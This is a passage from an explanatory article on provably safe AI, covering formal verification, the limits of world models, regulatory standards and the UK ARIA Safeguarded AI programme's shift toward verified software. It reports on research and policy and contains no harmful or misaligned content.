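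Some useful properties lie between these cases. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is easy to state that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. It is also easy to state that a DNA synthesis machine never makes any sequence on a fixed list of pathogens. CaMeL's rules about where an email assistant may send data are similar. Each rule covers less than people want from "safe". The DNA rule, for example, would allow a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list. But a guarantee for a narrow rule is still useful if other safeguards cover the rest.

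### Is the model of the world right?

A proof about the physical world holds only if the world behaves as the model does. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory exhaustively checked the design of a computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check could rule out errors in the design, but it didn't cover the physical landing or a defective transistor. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

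Critics conclude that the threats people fear most are too complex to model. To prove in general that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone, a verifier would need a model of its effects on the human body. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life was near the limit of what researchers could do. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible and says a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when our understanding of physics changes.

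Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow a whole set of possible behaviours for every person, and the verifier then has to prove safety for all of them. It can also carry its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

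$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A 1,000-step plan is safe with a probability of at least 99.9% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, but the bound is only 37% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand. The proof doesn't determine $\varepsilon$, so researchers have to estimate it from observations, and their estimate may be wrong when conditions change. A guarantee about the physical world therefore includes a statistical claim, even if the rest of it is rigorous.

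They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build such models, but the resulting bound may still be too loose to use. For example, a model that allows every possible human behaviour may make nearly every action look unsafe.

A better theory of structures made bridges far safer than trial and error had. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the theory later cut the rate to below 0.4%. But that figure is a measured failure rate, and engineers use the theory with safety margins instead of proving that a bridge can't fall.

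### Scale and attackers

For the largest networks, verifiers can so far prove only narrow properties. Advocates of proof expect AI to help. Tegmark and Omohundro cite systems that proved 56.5% of the theorems in one formal library in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022, and they argue that proofs become much easier when developers design a program and its proof together. Their argument is plausible for software, but AI helps less with a requirement like "do no harm", because a theorem prover must start from a specification, and Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification.

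A failure rate measured over three million miles of driving applies to later miles on similar roads. As with images, it doesn't apply when an attacker searches for failures. Only a proof that covers a stated set of inputs gives a guarantee against such an attacker.

Conditions can also change without an attacker. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make the earlier test miles a poor predictor of later failures. Developers can keep updating the estimate from failures after release, but only if the early failures are tolerable. The case for proof is much stronger when a system's first failure could be a catastrophe, although such systems are often the hardest to specify.

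### What rules and standards ask for

Regulators have mostly chosen to accept a mix of evidence. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle, and providers will have to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The article lists backup plans as one way to achieve robustness and requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. It doesn't set a perturbation radius or require a proof, so a provider could rely on adversarial training and tests if these are appropriate to the risk.

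The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, including how to state a property, choose a domain of inputs and select a suitable technique. One such property is stability, which means that the output stays the same or nearly the same across the domain. The standard gives developers who want a proof a common method, but it doesn't require a proof or specify how large the domain should be.

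The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes further in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA asks applicants to define the system's operating conditions, give quantified bounds on how well the model generalises, and verify that it is stable and robust across those conditions. Formal methods are one possible way to do this. For large networks, applicants would probably have to get the generalisation bounds from a held-out test set that represents the real operating conditions.

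None of these documents treats a proof about the network as sufficient. That is reasonable given the collisions Bak and Tran found, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement.

### Guaranteed-safety programmes in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the best-known attempt to put the framework into practice. Its original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme would build a language and platform for models, specifications and proofs, another would use frontier AI to build the models and train verifiable systems, and a third would apply the results.

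In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it had stopped selecting a team for the second part. It widened the first part from controlling physical systems to a general toolkit for mathematical assurance, which would also cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the original second part as cancelled in a strategic pivot.

In May 2026, ARIA updated its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* and narrowed the application to cybersecurity, citing the rapid advance of frontier AI. According to the thesis, the open-source toolkit should let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified software and other artefacts at unprecedented speed. In a new call for the second part, open until 1 July 2026, ARIA asked for the most ambitious security-critical systems that teams can verify today.

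The pivot moves the programme towards properties that people can write down. A specification for a secure program can be exact, and the threat of attack gives developers a strong reason to want proof. ARIA didn't say a gatekeeper is impossible, and a better toolkit might eventually help to build one. For now, the programme is concentrating on proofs about software and has put aside the harder task of bounding what an AI agent does to the world.
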